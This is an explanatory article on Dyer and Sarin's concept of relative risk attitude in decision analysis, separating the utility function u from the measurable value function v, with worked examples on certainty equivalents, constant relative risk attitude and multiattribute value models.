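# Dyer and Sarin's relative risk attitude in decision analysis

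## Two reasons for preferring a sure thing

Relative risk attitude is a concept from decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory that helps people choose by modelling their preferences and the uncertainties they face. It describes how a person responds to risk after accounting for how strongly the person values the possible outcomes. The standard measure of risk attitude compares a person's choices among gambles with only the raw amounts at stake, such as dollars or units of a good. James Dyer, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Rakesh Sarin, of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that this mixes a person's feelings about the outcomes with the person's feelings about taking chances. They proposed a way to separate the two in *Relative Risk Aversion* (1981), a working paper that *Management Science* published the next year.

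In Dyer and Sarin's opening example, a person can have three oranges for sure, or a gamble that yields eight oranges with probability one half and none otherwise. The person prefers more oranges to fewer and finds the two options equally good. Since the gamble yields four oranges on average, the person is in effect giving up an orange to avoid it, which counts as risk aversion on the standard definition. Suppose the person also feels, with no gamble involved, that going from no oranges to three is as large an improvement as going from three to eight. If having no oranges has a value of 0 and having three has a value of 1, then having eight has a value of 2. The gamble therefore has an average value of 1, the same as three oranges for sure. The indifference is fully explained by the later oranges adding less value than the earlier ones, without any dislike of gambling, so Dyer and Sarin call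 this person relatively risk neutral.

The same confusion can make someone look like a gambler. Fleisher's (1985) dissertation in agricultural economics, *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk*, describes a buyer of tractor services who values two units at 3, four units at 5 and six units at 8. This buyer prefers an even chance of two or six units to four units for sure, because the gamble has an average value of 5.5 and the sure thing has a value of 5. An observer who saw only the choice would infer a taste for risk, but the buyer takes the gamble because the last two units are worth more to them than the two before.

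### Utility and the standard measure

A lottery is an option that leads to specified outcomes with specified probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms in 1944. The theory covers people whose choices among lotteries meet four conditions, which Fleisher lists. First, the person can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Second, the rankings are transitive. Third, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Fourth, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. For anyone who meets these conditions, a utility function u assigns each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The person's choices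 determine u except for its zero and its unit.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good: three oranges, in the example. Where it falls short of the lottery's average outcome, the shortfall is the risk premium. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, writing in the mid-1960s, connected this premium to the curvature of u and proposed a local measure of risk aversion,

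r(x) = −u''(x)/u'(x),

where u'(x) is the slope of the utility function at x and u''(x) is the rate at which that slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of u. The measure is positive where u is concave (each further unit adds less utility than the last), zero where u is straight, and negative where u is convex. For a small gamble the risk premium is roughly r(x) times half the variance. Fleisher works through a case with u(x) = 4 ln x and an even chance of 2 or 8. The average outcome is 5, the variance is 9 and r(5) is 1/5, so the premium comes to about 0.9 and the certainty equivalent to about 4.1. The exact answer is 4, so the approximation holds up well even for a fairly wide gamble.

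This calculation doesn't explain why u bends. It could bend the same way for someone who soon has enough of the good, someone who hates not knowing what will happen, or someone who is a bit of both. To tell these people apart, an analyst needs a second function that can be measured without gambles.

### Strength of preference and how analysts measure it

Strength of preference is how much better one outcome seems than another when there is no risk. A measurable value function v represents it through differences. For any outcomes w, x, y and z,

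v(w) − v(x) ≥ v(y) − v(z)

holds exactly when the person regards the move from x to w as at least as great an improvement as the move from z to y.

In *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, Smith and Dyer (2021) illustrate this with a new doctor considering academic jobs in five cities. The doctor gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The scores rank the cities and also reflect the doctor's judgement that moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

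The zero and unit of v are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so replacing v by av + b, with a positive, changes no comparison between differences. Other transformations change some of these comparisons. On the doctor's original scores, the move from Boston to San Francisco is smaller than the move from Ann Arbor to Boston (40 against 60). Squaring the scores keeps the cities in the same order but makes the move from Boston to San Francisco much larger than the other (6,400 against 3,600).

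The ranking of differences determines v this precisely only when there are many outcomes to compare. With just five cities, Chicago could have 16 points instead of 15 without changing any comparison between two differences. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, points out that the usual axioms for v include a technical condition that in effect requires either infinitely many outcomes or outcomes equally spaced in value. A continuous quantity such as money can meet the condition, because between any two amounts a third lies halfway in value.

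The most common method of measurement also involves finding that halfway point, which analysts call the midvalue and Dyer and Sarin call the equal difference point. The analyst names the worst and best outcomes in a range and asks for the level at which the improvement from worst to middle equals the improvement from middle to best. For the oranges the answer is three, which scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The analyst then splits each half in the same way to find the points that score 0.25 and 0.75, and continues until there are enough points to draw the curve. Direct rating is quicker. The person gives the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, then places the others so that the gaps between them reflect the sizes of the improvements, as the doctor did with the cities.

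### Why choices among lotteries cannot supply v

Both methods rely on introspection. To base the comparison on choices instead, one could define the move from x to w as greater than the move from z to y whenever the person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y. But Dyer and Sarin show that this makes the certainty equivalent of an even-chance lottery the midvalue by definition. Anyone indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of none or eight would count as placing three oranges halfway in value between none and eight, even if they value every orange alike and are only nervous about gambles. The method makes v a copy of u, and so assumes an answer to the question that v was supposed to help settle. An earlier paper by Sarin identified the extra condition that would justify the method: a person's ranking of differences between outcomes in one uncertain state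 of the world must not depend on what the other states have in common. Expected utility theory does not include that condition.

Daniel Ellsberg had explained in 1954 why the two functions are so easy to mistake for each other. Fleisher retells the argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and must choose between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The nineteenth-century economists who thought of utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction would compare U(B) with pU(A) + (1 − p)U(C), and so would von Neumann and Morgenstern. Rearranged, the rule is to take the lottery when

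p[U(A) − U(B)] > (1 − p)[U(B) − U(C)],

which looks like a weighing of one difference in satisfaction against another. The arithmetic is the same for both schools, but the numbers come from different places. The older economists took theirs from introspection and predicted the choice without having seen the person gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took theirs from the person's other gambles, and claimed only that some risky choices would be consistent with others. The two sets of numbers need not agree, and where they disagree they can predict different choices.

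John Harsanyi, the economist and game theorist, took the opposing view that u and v should coincide, so that preferences among lotteries depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes and not on a separate attitude to risk. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stressed that the theory leaves out any pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself, and held that people had often misinterpreted u because they overlooked this. Ellsberg and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn objected to the general idea that u and v should coincide, on the grounds that the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk and so do not tie v to choices among lotteries. The two sides do not quite contradict each other, because Harsanyi is recommending how to gamble, and his recommendation has content only if v means something apart from u. The dispute continues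 in welfare economics. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, proved that natural working assumptions lead to a measure of welfare that differs from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and captures intensity while using only ordinal evidence such as choices.

### The limits of willingness to pay

Prices can also tie v to choices. If w is exactly as good as x plus $a, and y is exactly as good as z plus $b, one can call the move from x to w a greater improvement than the move from z to y when a is larger than b. The doctor in Smith and Dyer's example might be indifferent between $100,000 a year in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, with salaries adjusted for the cost of living. Los Angeles is then worth $20,000 a year more than Ann Arbor to the doctor.

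The method brings in a second attribute, money, that may have had no part in the original decision. It also works only under difference independence, which here means that an improvement in location must feel equally large at every salary. Smith and Dyer add that the usual form of the method makes value linear in money. If an extra thousand dollars meant less to the doctor at a high salary than at a low one, the doctor would pay more for San Francisco when earning more, and a dollar would no longer represent a fixed amount of value. So the method cannot detect a diminishing value of money, which is the pattern an analyst of financial gambles would most want to find. In some public decisions, the experts whose judgements matter also have little to do with the budget, so it makes little sense to ask them about payment.

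### The objection that the judgements mean nothing

This leaves introspection, which many economists distrust. Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare the strengths of two preferences, he would respond "by asking what it meant". The remark reflects a complaint that such judgements are not operational, since they correspond to no choice that anyone makes or could make. Fishburn also discussed the difficulty that an analyst cannot check a rating or a midvalue by watching what the person does. Another objection is that a person who wants only to choose well can do without v, because expected utility already ranks every lottery. Dyer and Sarin grant this, but argue that v gives insight into why people choose as they do, and that some analyses, such as those that combine the judgements of several experts, require the two influences separately.

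The reply to the objection that strength of preference has no meaning comes from practice. Smith and Dyer wrote their article as an argument between themselves, with Smith as the sceptic, and in it Dyer reports that people are quite willing to compare improvements even when no money changes hands. Analysts also depend on such comparisons more than they tend to notice. A model built for the US Air Force in the 1990s scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes, and the project teams agreed on whether each attribute's value curve was straight, concave, convex or S-shaped. A curve's shape is meaningful only if differences in value are, because otherwise one could change the shape freely without changing the order of the outcomes. A stricter method finds such curves from trade-offs between attributes, without using strength of preference, but Smith and Dyer know of only one application and doubt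 that the people in that study really made the trade-offs.

This reply is good evidence that people can answer the questions and that analysts would struggle without them. It is weaker evidence that the answers measure anything definite, because people also readily answer vague questions. Gerasimou helps somewhat by listing observable signs that might track intensity: ratings, willingness to pay, how fast and how consistently someone chooses, how far someone will travel, and brain activity. Each sign requires its own assumption, for example that people choose faster when they care more.

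Gerasimou's main criticism is that v requires too much precision. If v is unique up to its zero and unit, then a person who prefers a to b more than c to d must do so by an exact ratio, as though people could measure their own feelings exactly. Gerasimou's alternative keeps the ranking of intensities but drops the requirement that they add up, so the intensity of a over c need not be the sum of a over b and b over c. This is more plausible for real people, but it doesn't suit Dyer and Sarin's purpose, because they compare the curvature of u and v, and a ranking of intensities without measurable differences has no curvature.

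### Intrinsic and relative risk aversion

The most direct forerunner of Dyer and Sarin's work was a manuscript that David Bell and Howard Raiffa circulated at Harvard in 1979, later published as *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988). Their decision maker is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing, a lottery worth $2,500 on average. The $1,000 gap could have two explanations. The first $2,500 may seem worth far more than the second, and the uncertainty may make the person nervous. Bell and Raiffa call these strength of preference and intrinsic risk aversion, and ask how much of the gap each one explains. Suppose the person puts the midvalue of the range from nothing to $5,000 at $2,000. Then $500 of the gap comes from the diminishing value of money and the other $500 from intrinsic risk aversion.

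Dyer and Sarin had practical reasons for asking. Many procedures for measuring utility consist of questions about gambles, which make people uncomfortable. Procedures for measuring value often include no questions about risk, but people still use the results to make risky decisions.

Several later authors have kept Bell and Raiffa's word "intrinsic" for what Dyer and Sarin call "relative", and Fleisher explains why. To an economist, relative risk aversion already means something else, namely the coefficient

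−x·u''(x)/u'(x),

which is r(x) multiplied by the amount x. It gives the percentage by which marginal utility falls when x rises by one per cent. "Relative" there means relative to the size of x, and v does not enter at all. Someone with u(x) = ln x has a coefficient of 1 at every level of wealth. In Dyer and Sarin's sense the same person is risk neutral if v is also logarithmic, risk averse if v is a straight line, and risk prone if v bends more sharply than the logarithm.

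The size of the economists' coefficient also depends on the choice of outcome variable and on how that variable is defined or measured, as Meyer and Meyer (2005) emphasise in *Relative Risk Aversion*. Suppose a person with $100,000 in the bank and logarithmic utility for total wealth gains another $100,000. The coefficient is 1 if x stands for total wealth and one half if x stands for the gain, although the person and the choices are the same. Utility written as a function of value avoids this problem, because relabelling the outcomes changes neither how good they seem nor which lotteries the person prefers.

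## The measure and what follows from it

### Value satiation

Dyer and Sarin compare how sharply u bends with how sharply v bends. Pratt and Arrow's r(x) already measures the bend in u. In their 1981 working paper, Dyer and Sarin measure the bend in v with the same formula,

m(x) = −v''(x)/v'(x),

and call it the coefficient of value satiation. It is positive where each further unit adds less value than the one before, zero where every unit adds the same, and negative where further units add more and more.

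To see what a particular size of m(x) means, suppose a person who has x gains a small amount h. If value kept rising at its starting rate v'(x), the gain would add h·v'(x). With satiation it adds only as much as some smaller amount Δ would add at the starting rate, so v(x + h) = v(x) + Δ·v'(x). Dyer and Sarin call the shortfall h − Δ the satiation sacrifice. For small h, v(x + h) is close to v(x) + h·v'(x) + ½h²·v''(x), which gives

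h − Δ ≈ ½h²·m(x).

If v(x) = √x, for example, then m(x) = 1/(2x). If someone with 100 units gains 10 more, the formula gives a sacrifice of 0.25, so the ten units add about as much value as 9.75 units would at the starting rate. The exact figure is 9.76. Pratt's risk premium has the same form, since a gamble that adds or subtracts h with equal chances has a variance of h² and therefore a premium of about ½h²·r(x).

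m(x) can also be interpreted using only comparisons between improvements. With v(x) = √x, the step from 90 to 100 supplies about 51.25 per cent of the value gained in going from 90 to 110. In general, the step from x − h to x supplies a share of roughly ½ + ¼h·m(x) of the value gained in going from x − h to x + h. In the example, this share is also the probability of getting 110 rather than 90 at which a person with no separate attitude to risk would give up a sure 100 for the gamble.

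### Writing utility as a function of value

Dyer and Sarin assume that u and v both rise with x and are smooth enough to differentiate twice. Each level of value then goes with exactly one level of utility, so there is a function U with

u(x) = U(v(x)).

The curvature of U is the relative risk attitude, and the Pratt–Arrow formula applied to U measures it:

R(v) = −U''(v)/U'(v).

Nobody has to estimate U directly to learn the sign of R. Differentiating u(x) = U(v(x)) once, and then again, gives

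u'(x) = U'(v)·v'(x)

u''(x) = U''(v)·v'(x)² + U'(v)·v''(x).

Dividing the second line by the first and changing the signs gives r(x) = R(v)·v'(x) + m(x), or

r(x) − m(x) = v'(x)·R(v).

Since v'(x) is positive, R has the same sign as r(x) − m(x). A person is relatively risk averse at x if r(x) exceeds m(x), relatively risk neutral if the two are equal, and relatively risk prone if r(x) is below m(x). If a person is relatively risk neutral at every x, u and v differ at most in their zero and unit.

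Dietrich proves the same identity for welfare, with the signs reversed so that positive numbers indicate a taste for risk. He explains that v'(x) appears in it because an attitude to risk in value can affect choices about x only to the extent that value changes with x. Where v is nearly flat, even a strong dislike of risk in value has little effect on those choices.

The size of R, unlike its sign, depends on the unit of v. Scoring value from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 multiplies v'(x) by ten and so divides R by ten. To say that one person is more relatively risk averse than another, an analyst therefore has to put both people's values on a common scale, for instance by giving the same two outcomes the same scores for each person. This convention does not establish that the two people care equally about the difference between those outcomes.

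### A test with two questions

An analyst can also find the sign without fitting any curves. The analyst asks the person for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of y or z, and for the equal difference point between y and z. The value of the equal difference point is the average of the values of y and z. If U is concave, the utility of this point is greater than the average of the utilities of y and z, so the person prefers the point to the lottery, and the certainty equivalent lies below it. If U is convex, the certainty equivalent lies above it. Dyer and Sarin call the equal difference point minus the certainty equivalent the relative risk premium. It is positive for relative risk aversion, zero for neutrality and negative for proneness.

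Suppose again that v(x) = √x, and consider an even chance of 0 or 100. The average outcome is 50. The outcomes have values of 0 and 10, so the equal difference point is 25, whose value of 5 is halfway between them. The table classifies four people who share this value function but give different certainty equivalents.

| Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Relative risk premium | Pratt–Arrow attitude | Relative attitude |
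|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 | 9 | averse | averse |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | averse | neutral |
| 36 | 14 | −11 | averse | prone |
| 60 | −10 | −35 | prone | prone |

The person who answers 36 gives up 14 units of average outcome to avoid the gamble, but would not exchange the gamble, which has an average value of 5, for a sure value below 6. In Fleisher's terms, the risk premium of 14 is the sum of 25 from satiation and −11 from attitude to risk.

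A person can also be risk prone on the standard measure but relatively risk averse. If v(x) = x², the equal difference point between 0 and 10 is about 7.1. Someone who finds an even chance of 0 or 10 as good as a sure 6 is risk prone on the standard measure because 6 is more than the average of 5, but relatively risk averse because 6 is less than 7.1.

A single gamble shows only whether U is concave or convex on balance between its two outcomes. U could be concave in one part of the range and convex in another. An analyst can conclude that someone is relatively risk averse throughout the range only if the equal difference point exceeds the certainty equivalent on every interval within it.

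### Constant relative risk attitude

The simplest possibility is that R is the same number k at every level of value. Then U''(v) = −k·U'(v), so the slope of U shrinks or grows at a constant proportional rate as value rises. Only three kinds of function behave like this, apart from changes of zero and unit:

- u(x) = −e^(−k·v(x)) if k is positive, for constant relative risk aversion;
- u(x) = v(x) if k is zero;
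- u(x) = e^(−k·v(x)) if k is negative, for constant relative risk proneness.

A single number, k, then links u to v, so an analyst who knows v needs in principle only one certainty equivalent to find u. If the person who answered 16 in the table has a constant relative risk attitude, k is about 0.082.

Dietrich states constancy without derivatives. If every outcome of a lottery improves by the same amount of value, the sure value that is as good as the lottery must rise by that amount too. For the person who answered 36, an even chance of values 0 and 10 is as good as a sure value of 6, so an even chance of values 10 and 20 must be as good as a sure value of 16. In terms of outcomes, an even chance of 100 or 400 is as good as a sure 256, which is more than its average of 250. The Pratt–Arrow measure classifies this person as risk averse for the smaller gamble and risk prone for the larger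 one, although their attitude to risk in value is the same in both.

Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant. As Fleisher describes their approach, they first rescaled money and other outcomes so that each unit had the same value anywhere on the scale. They then expected the person's utility function over the rescaled outcomes to always be negative exponential, with the exponent capturing the person's basic psychological attitude to risk. Rescaling removes one reason to treat a gamble differently at different starting points, which is that the same number of dollars means less to someone who already has many. But a person might still be more cautious when badly off.

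Dietrich derives the constancy of R from two explicit assumptions. The first is that a person judges a gamble by the changes in value it could bring, regardless of the starting point. The second is that the person's ranking of final outcomes and lotteries does not depend on the current situation. Suppose a person at a value of 10 is indifferent between staying there and taking an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1. The first assumption implies that the person would also be indifferent between staying at 20 and taking the same gamble there. The second implies that both indifferences belong to one fixed ranking, in which 10 is as good as an even chance of 12 or 9, and 20 is as good as an even chance of 22 or 19. Repeating this for other gambles and starting points gives a constant R.

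The second assumption is standard in rational choice theory. The argument depends mainly on the first, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Dietrich defends it as a description of character, since some people are cautious and others reckless whatever their circumstances. That makes constancy a reasonable psychological hypothesis, and Smidts (1997), in *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference*, found that an exponential relation fitted farmers' answers better than a linear one. Dietrich's defence gives weaker support to the claim that rationality requires constancy, because a person can satisfy every axiom of expected utility with a U of any increasing shape. Dietrich also considers an alternative in which people have a constant attitude to ratios of value, so that they become less averse to a given risk as they become better off. But ratios of value are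 meaningful only if value has a natural zero, and comparisons between improvements do not establish one.

### What constancy implies for the standard measure

The identity linking r, m and R shows which combinations of attitudes can occur together. Suppose v(x) = −e^(−θx), with θ positive, so that m(x) equals θ everywhere, and suppose R is a positive constant k. Since v'(x) = θe^(−θx),

r(x) = kθe^(−θx) + θ,

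which falls towards θ as x grows. With θ = 0.01 and k = 2, for example, r is 0.030 at x = 0, about 0.017 at x = 100 and about 0.011 at x = 300. A gamble over a fixed number of units covers a smaller and smaller range of value as x increases, so the person's dislike of risk in value matters less. Dyer and Sarin suggest that this may help to explain why decreasing Pratt–Arrow risk aversion seems such a natural description of people, even though neither component of the person's attitude changes here.

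Dietrich gives a similar argument against assuming that Pratt–Arrow risk aversion is constant. Suppose someone is indifferent between owning $2,000 and having equal chances of owning nothing or $10,000. If r is constant, they must also be indifferent between owning $102,000 and having equal chances of owning $100,000 or $110,000. Most people would want more than $102,000 in place of the second gamble, because it puts much less of their welfare at risk. Dietrich shows that r and R can both be constant only for a few special shapes of v. One is a straight line, for which r and R differ only by the unit of value.

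It is tempting to fit one exponential curve to u and another to v, which makes r equal to a constant c and m equal to a constant θ. But the identity then gives

R = (c − θ)/(θe^(−θx)).

R changes with x unless c and θ are equal or v is a straight line, in which case θ is zero and this formula does not apply. If c is 0.02 and θ is 0.01, R is 1 at x = 0, about 2.7 at x = 100 and about 7.4 at x = 200. So an analyst who accepts Bell and Raiffa's argument cannot describe a person by two different exponential curves, however well each fits the person's answers, unless the person values every unit equally.

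The identity can also be used to look for v when only u is known. Suppose the economists' coefficient of relative risk aversion, x·r(x), is a constant c greater than 1, so that u(x) = −x^(1−c), and suppose R is a positive constant k. Then −e^(−k·v(x)) must match u except for its zero and unit, which gives

v(x) = −(1/k)·ln(a·x^(1−c) + b),

where a is positive. The constant b is not determined by the person's choices among lotteries. If b is zero, v is logarithmic and m(x) = 1/x, but other values of b give value functions that fit the same choices. Constancy therefore narrows down v without identifying it.

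Dietrich identifies v by adding the assumption that outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad in value. A positive b would put a ceiling on v as x grows, and a negative b would leave v undefined for large x, so b must be zero and v must be logarithmic. Dietrich supports the assumption by imagining a series of outcomes, each better than the last by an equal step of value. Someone who thinks that wealth can improve a life only so far would deny that the series can go on without limit.

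### When u and v must coincide

Sarin (1982), in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, set out conditions under which u does measure strength of preference. They concern acts, options that yield a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. Sarin requires that if a person regards the difference between acts a and b as equal to the difference between acts a′ and b′ in every state, the person also regards the overall differences as equal. This condition rests on the earlier assumption that outcomes shared in the other states do not matter.

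A coin toss shows why this rules out a separate attitude to risk. Suppose v(x) = √x, and consider raising the payoff on heads from 0 to 100. If tails pays 0, this turns a sure 0 into an even chance of 0 or 100. If tails pays 100, it turns that same gamble into a sure 100. The change on heads is the same in both cases and the payoff on tails stays fixed, so under Sarin's condition the two improvements are equally large. The gamble must then lie halfway in value between 0 and 100, so its certainty equivalent is 25, the equal difference point.

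The person who gave a certainty equivalent of 16 violates the condition. The gamble has a value of 4 for them, so raising the payoff on heads from 0 to 100 is an improvement of 4 when tails pays 0 and of 6 when tails pays 100. Yet this person can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and also those of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory does not take probabilities as given. Savage's axioms require that a preference between two acts not depend on outcomes they share, and this person prefers 100 to 0 on heads whatever tails pays. Sarin's condition goes further than these axioms because it also restricts how much a person prefers one act to another.

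Harsanyi's view that u and v should coincide therefore requires more than expected utility theory. A relatively risk-averse person could reply that an improvement is worth more when it removes a risk than when it creates one, and nothing in the axioms makes that reply irrational. Wakker (1994) recounts in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* that von Neumann and Morgenstern did write about ordering differences in utility, but added that such language was "not part of our rigorous, axiomatic, system".

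Wakker nevertheless wants a single utility function that applies with or without risk, and attributes the rest of a person's risk attitude to how they treat probabilities. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person transforms the chance of getting a given outcome or something better before using it to weight values. Someone who treats a chance of one half as 0.4 gives the gamble between 0 and 100 a value of 4, and so a certainty equivalent of 16, even though u and v are identical. Wakker argues that such distortions, along with measurement errors and differences between methods of questioning, could account for apparent gaps between u and v. Dyer and Sarin's approach also relies on expected utility theory, which is known to conflict with some of the choices people actually make.

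These explanations fit the gamble between 0 and 100 equally well, but they imply different certainty equivalents for a narrower gamble. For an even chance of 16 or 36, with values of 4 and 6, a weight of 0.4 on the better outcome gives a certainty equivalent of about 23. A constant relative risk attitude that fits the wider gamble gives about 24.6. This is much closer to the equal difference point of 25 because the curvature of U matters little over a short range of value.

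## Decisions with several attributes, experts or people

Most decisions that analysts work on involve more than one attribute. A car buyer cares about cost and appearance, and a patient cares about the length and the quality of life. An analyst could ask about gambles on each attribute separately and then combine the answers. Relative risk attitude suggests another procedure. The analyst first builds one measurable value function v over all the attributes, using questions that involve no risk, and then applies a single function U to total value:

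u(x, y) = U(v(x, y)).

Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, points out that v and U together determine the person's attitude to gambles on every attribute, so the analyst cannot also choose a separate utility function for each attribute. In one of Abbas's examples, well-being is consumption x multiplied by a power of health y, where y runs from 0 (instant painless death) to 1 (no disability). If the power is 1 and the relative risk attitude is a constant γ, the Pratt–Arrow measure for consumption is γy. Someone with health of 0.5 therefore looks half as risk averse about consumption as someone in full health, even though both have the same attitude to risk in well-being, because each dollar adds half as much to their well-being.

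### When scores can be added

The simplest value function over several attributes is a weighted sum,

v = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where each attribute's score runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1. Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, gave conditions under which such a sum represents strength of preference. The first is mutual preferential independence: trade-offs among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. With three or more attributes, this alone guarantees that some weighted sum ranks the outcomes correctly. For differences in the sum to have a meaning, the person's judgements must also satisfy difference consistency, which says that if x is better than y, moving to x from something worse than both is a bigger improvement than moving to y from there. Finally, at least one attribute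 must be difference independent of the others, so that an improvement on it feels equally large whatever their levels.

A weaker condition can replace difference independence. Under weak difference independence, the levels of the other attributes may change the size of improvements on an attribute, but not their order. Combined with mutual preferential independence, this allows v to be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

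1 + λv = (1 + λw₁v₁)(1 + λw₂v₂)…(1 + λwₙvₙ),

where the constant λ shows how the attributes interact and the weights no longer add up to 1.

Dyer and Sarin adapted this result from a theorem about utility functions. Deichtmann and Sainfort (1997), in *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, showed that the adapted result needs an additional technical condition, because u and v are not unique in quite the same way. Probabilities vary continuously, so choices among lotteries can determine u up to the choice of zero and unit even when there are only a few outcomes. A few outcomes are not enough to determine v to the same degree, as the example of the doctor's five cities showed.

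### How standard questions can fail

Quality of life and length of life often violate difference independence, because better health is worth more to someone who will enjoy it for longer. Smith and Dyer show what can go wrong with an example in which a person's value function is the product of quality of life q, the square root of the number of years l, and a factor for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. Trade-offs between any two attributes do not depend on the third, so an additive function, the sum of the logarithms of the three factors, ranks the outcomes correctly.

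The analyst asks for the midvalue of quality between 0.2 and 1. The person naturally imagines everything else staying fixed and answers 0.6, since v rises in proportion to q. But the additive function needs a midvalue of about 0.447. To find it, the analyst would have to use the stricter trade-off method, which analysts almost never use. The analyst would ask for the level of quality at which the person would give up as many years to move from 0.2 to that level as to move from that level to 1. Starting from 50 years, the person would give up 40 years for either improvement.

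An analyst who accepts 0.6, and asks about years in the same way, will add a score for q to a score for √l. This model gives zero years of perfect health a higher score than zero years of poor health, although both are worthless to this person. It can also reverse realistic choices. With equal weights on quality and length, it scores five years at full quality above 25 years at a quality of 0.5 (0.66 against 0.54). The person prefers the longer option, because q√l is 2.5 for the 25 years and 2.2 for the five.

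The sum of logarithms avoids these mistakes, but an analyst still cannot use it to measure relative risk attitude. If the person is relatively risk neutral, u equals v, and utility is the exponential of the sum of logarithms. An analyst who mistook that sum for v would calculate R = −1 and call the person relatively risk prone. A multiplicative v solves both problems here. The person regards the step from 0.2 to 0.6 as equal to the step from 0.6 to 1 at every length of life, though both steps are about three times as large with 50 years to live as with five.

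Smith and Dyer therefore advise analysts to check both that trade-offs between two attributes do not depend on the levels of the others and that the size of an improvement in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. They found several published applications that justified an additive model by the first condition alone. If the second condition fails, an analyst can sometimes redefine the attributes so that it holds.

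### From total value to utility

Many analysts use a multiplicative utility function over the attributes,

1 + ku = (1 + ka₁u₁)(1 + ka₂u₂)…(1 + kaₙuₙ),

where the a's are scaling constants and k, which is greater than −1, describes how the attributes interact in gambles. (This k is not the constant relative risk attitude for which the same letter stood earlier.) If v is additive, the two forms together determine U. Contributions to v add up, while contributions to 1 + ku multiply, and a smooth function that turns sums into products is an exponential. So 1 + ku must equal some number raised to the power v. If u and v both run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, that number is 1 + k, and

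u = ((1 + k)^v − 1)/k.

Differentiating twice gives

R = −ln(1 + k).

The relative risk attitude is therefore constant. It is averse if k is negative and prone if k is positive, and u approaches v as k approaches zero. An analyst who finds that both forms fit a person has to accept constancy, even if Bell and Raiffa's argument for it is unconvincing. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* (1984) also uses the theory of functional equations to derive closed-form links between u and v. Similarly, in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), constant risk aversion along a single weighted index of several dimensions gives a utility function with an exponential in that index. However, that index describes sensitivity to risk and need not measure strength of preference.

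Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs and gives salary a weight of 0.6 and location a weight of 0.4. The safe job scores 0.4 on salary and 0.8 on location, for a total value of 0.56. The risky job has an even chance of a total of 0.9 or 0.3, depending on how the company does, so its average value is 0.6. A relatively risk-neutral person takes the risky job. If k is −0.75, R is about 1.39 and the comparison changes:

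| Option | Average value | Expected utility with k = −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Risky job | 0.60 | 0.70 |

This person takes the safe job, because the risky one is only as good to them as a sure total value of about 0.54. The choice switches at a k of about −0.59, so the analyst needs only a rough estimate of k to give advice. The analyst could get one by asking a single question: what sure total value would be as good as an even chance of the best level on both attributes or the worst level on both? Someone with k = −0.75 would answer about 0.34.

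### Using experts' judgements

In a large decision, the analyst may get the curve for each attribute from a different expert, while the organisation's leaders or the experts as a group set the trade-offs between attributes. If the curves are utility functions, the final model can mix the experts' different attitudes to risk. Dyer and Sarin propose taking only value functions from the experts and applying a single relative risk attitude, either the decision maker's or one the experts agree on.

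An ecologist advising on a dam might value every extra fish in a river equally, up to 1,000, but be cautious about gambles. Such an ecologist might find 350 fish for sure as good as an even chance of 1,000 or none. The ecologist's utility function would then give 350 fish a score of 0.5, while the value function would give them 0.35. If the minister who decides is relatively risk neutral, using the utility function would bring the ecologist's caution into the minister's decision. Using the value function avoids this, but the minister still has to accept the ecologist's view of how much each extra fish matters.

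### Moving the attitude between attributes

Dyer and Sarin also suggest a way to help a single decision maker who finds some gambles hard to think about. A car buyer may be able to answer questions about gambles on cost but not on appearance. The analyst can then find both u and v for cost, work out the relative risk attitude, and combine it with the buyer's value function for appearance to get a utility function for appearance.

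Dyer and Sarin warn that the two attributes need a common scale, and Abbas gives a simple case in which the discount factor provides one. Suppose a person values money received next year at β times the same amount now, and has a constant attitude to risk in total present value. The coefficient of risk aversion for next year's money is then β times the coefficient for this year's, because a gamble over the same number of dollars next year puts less present value at risk.

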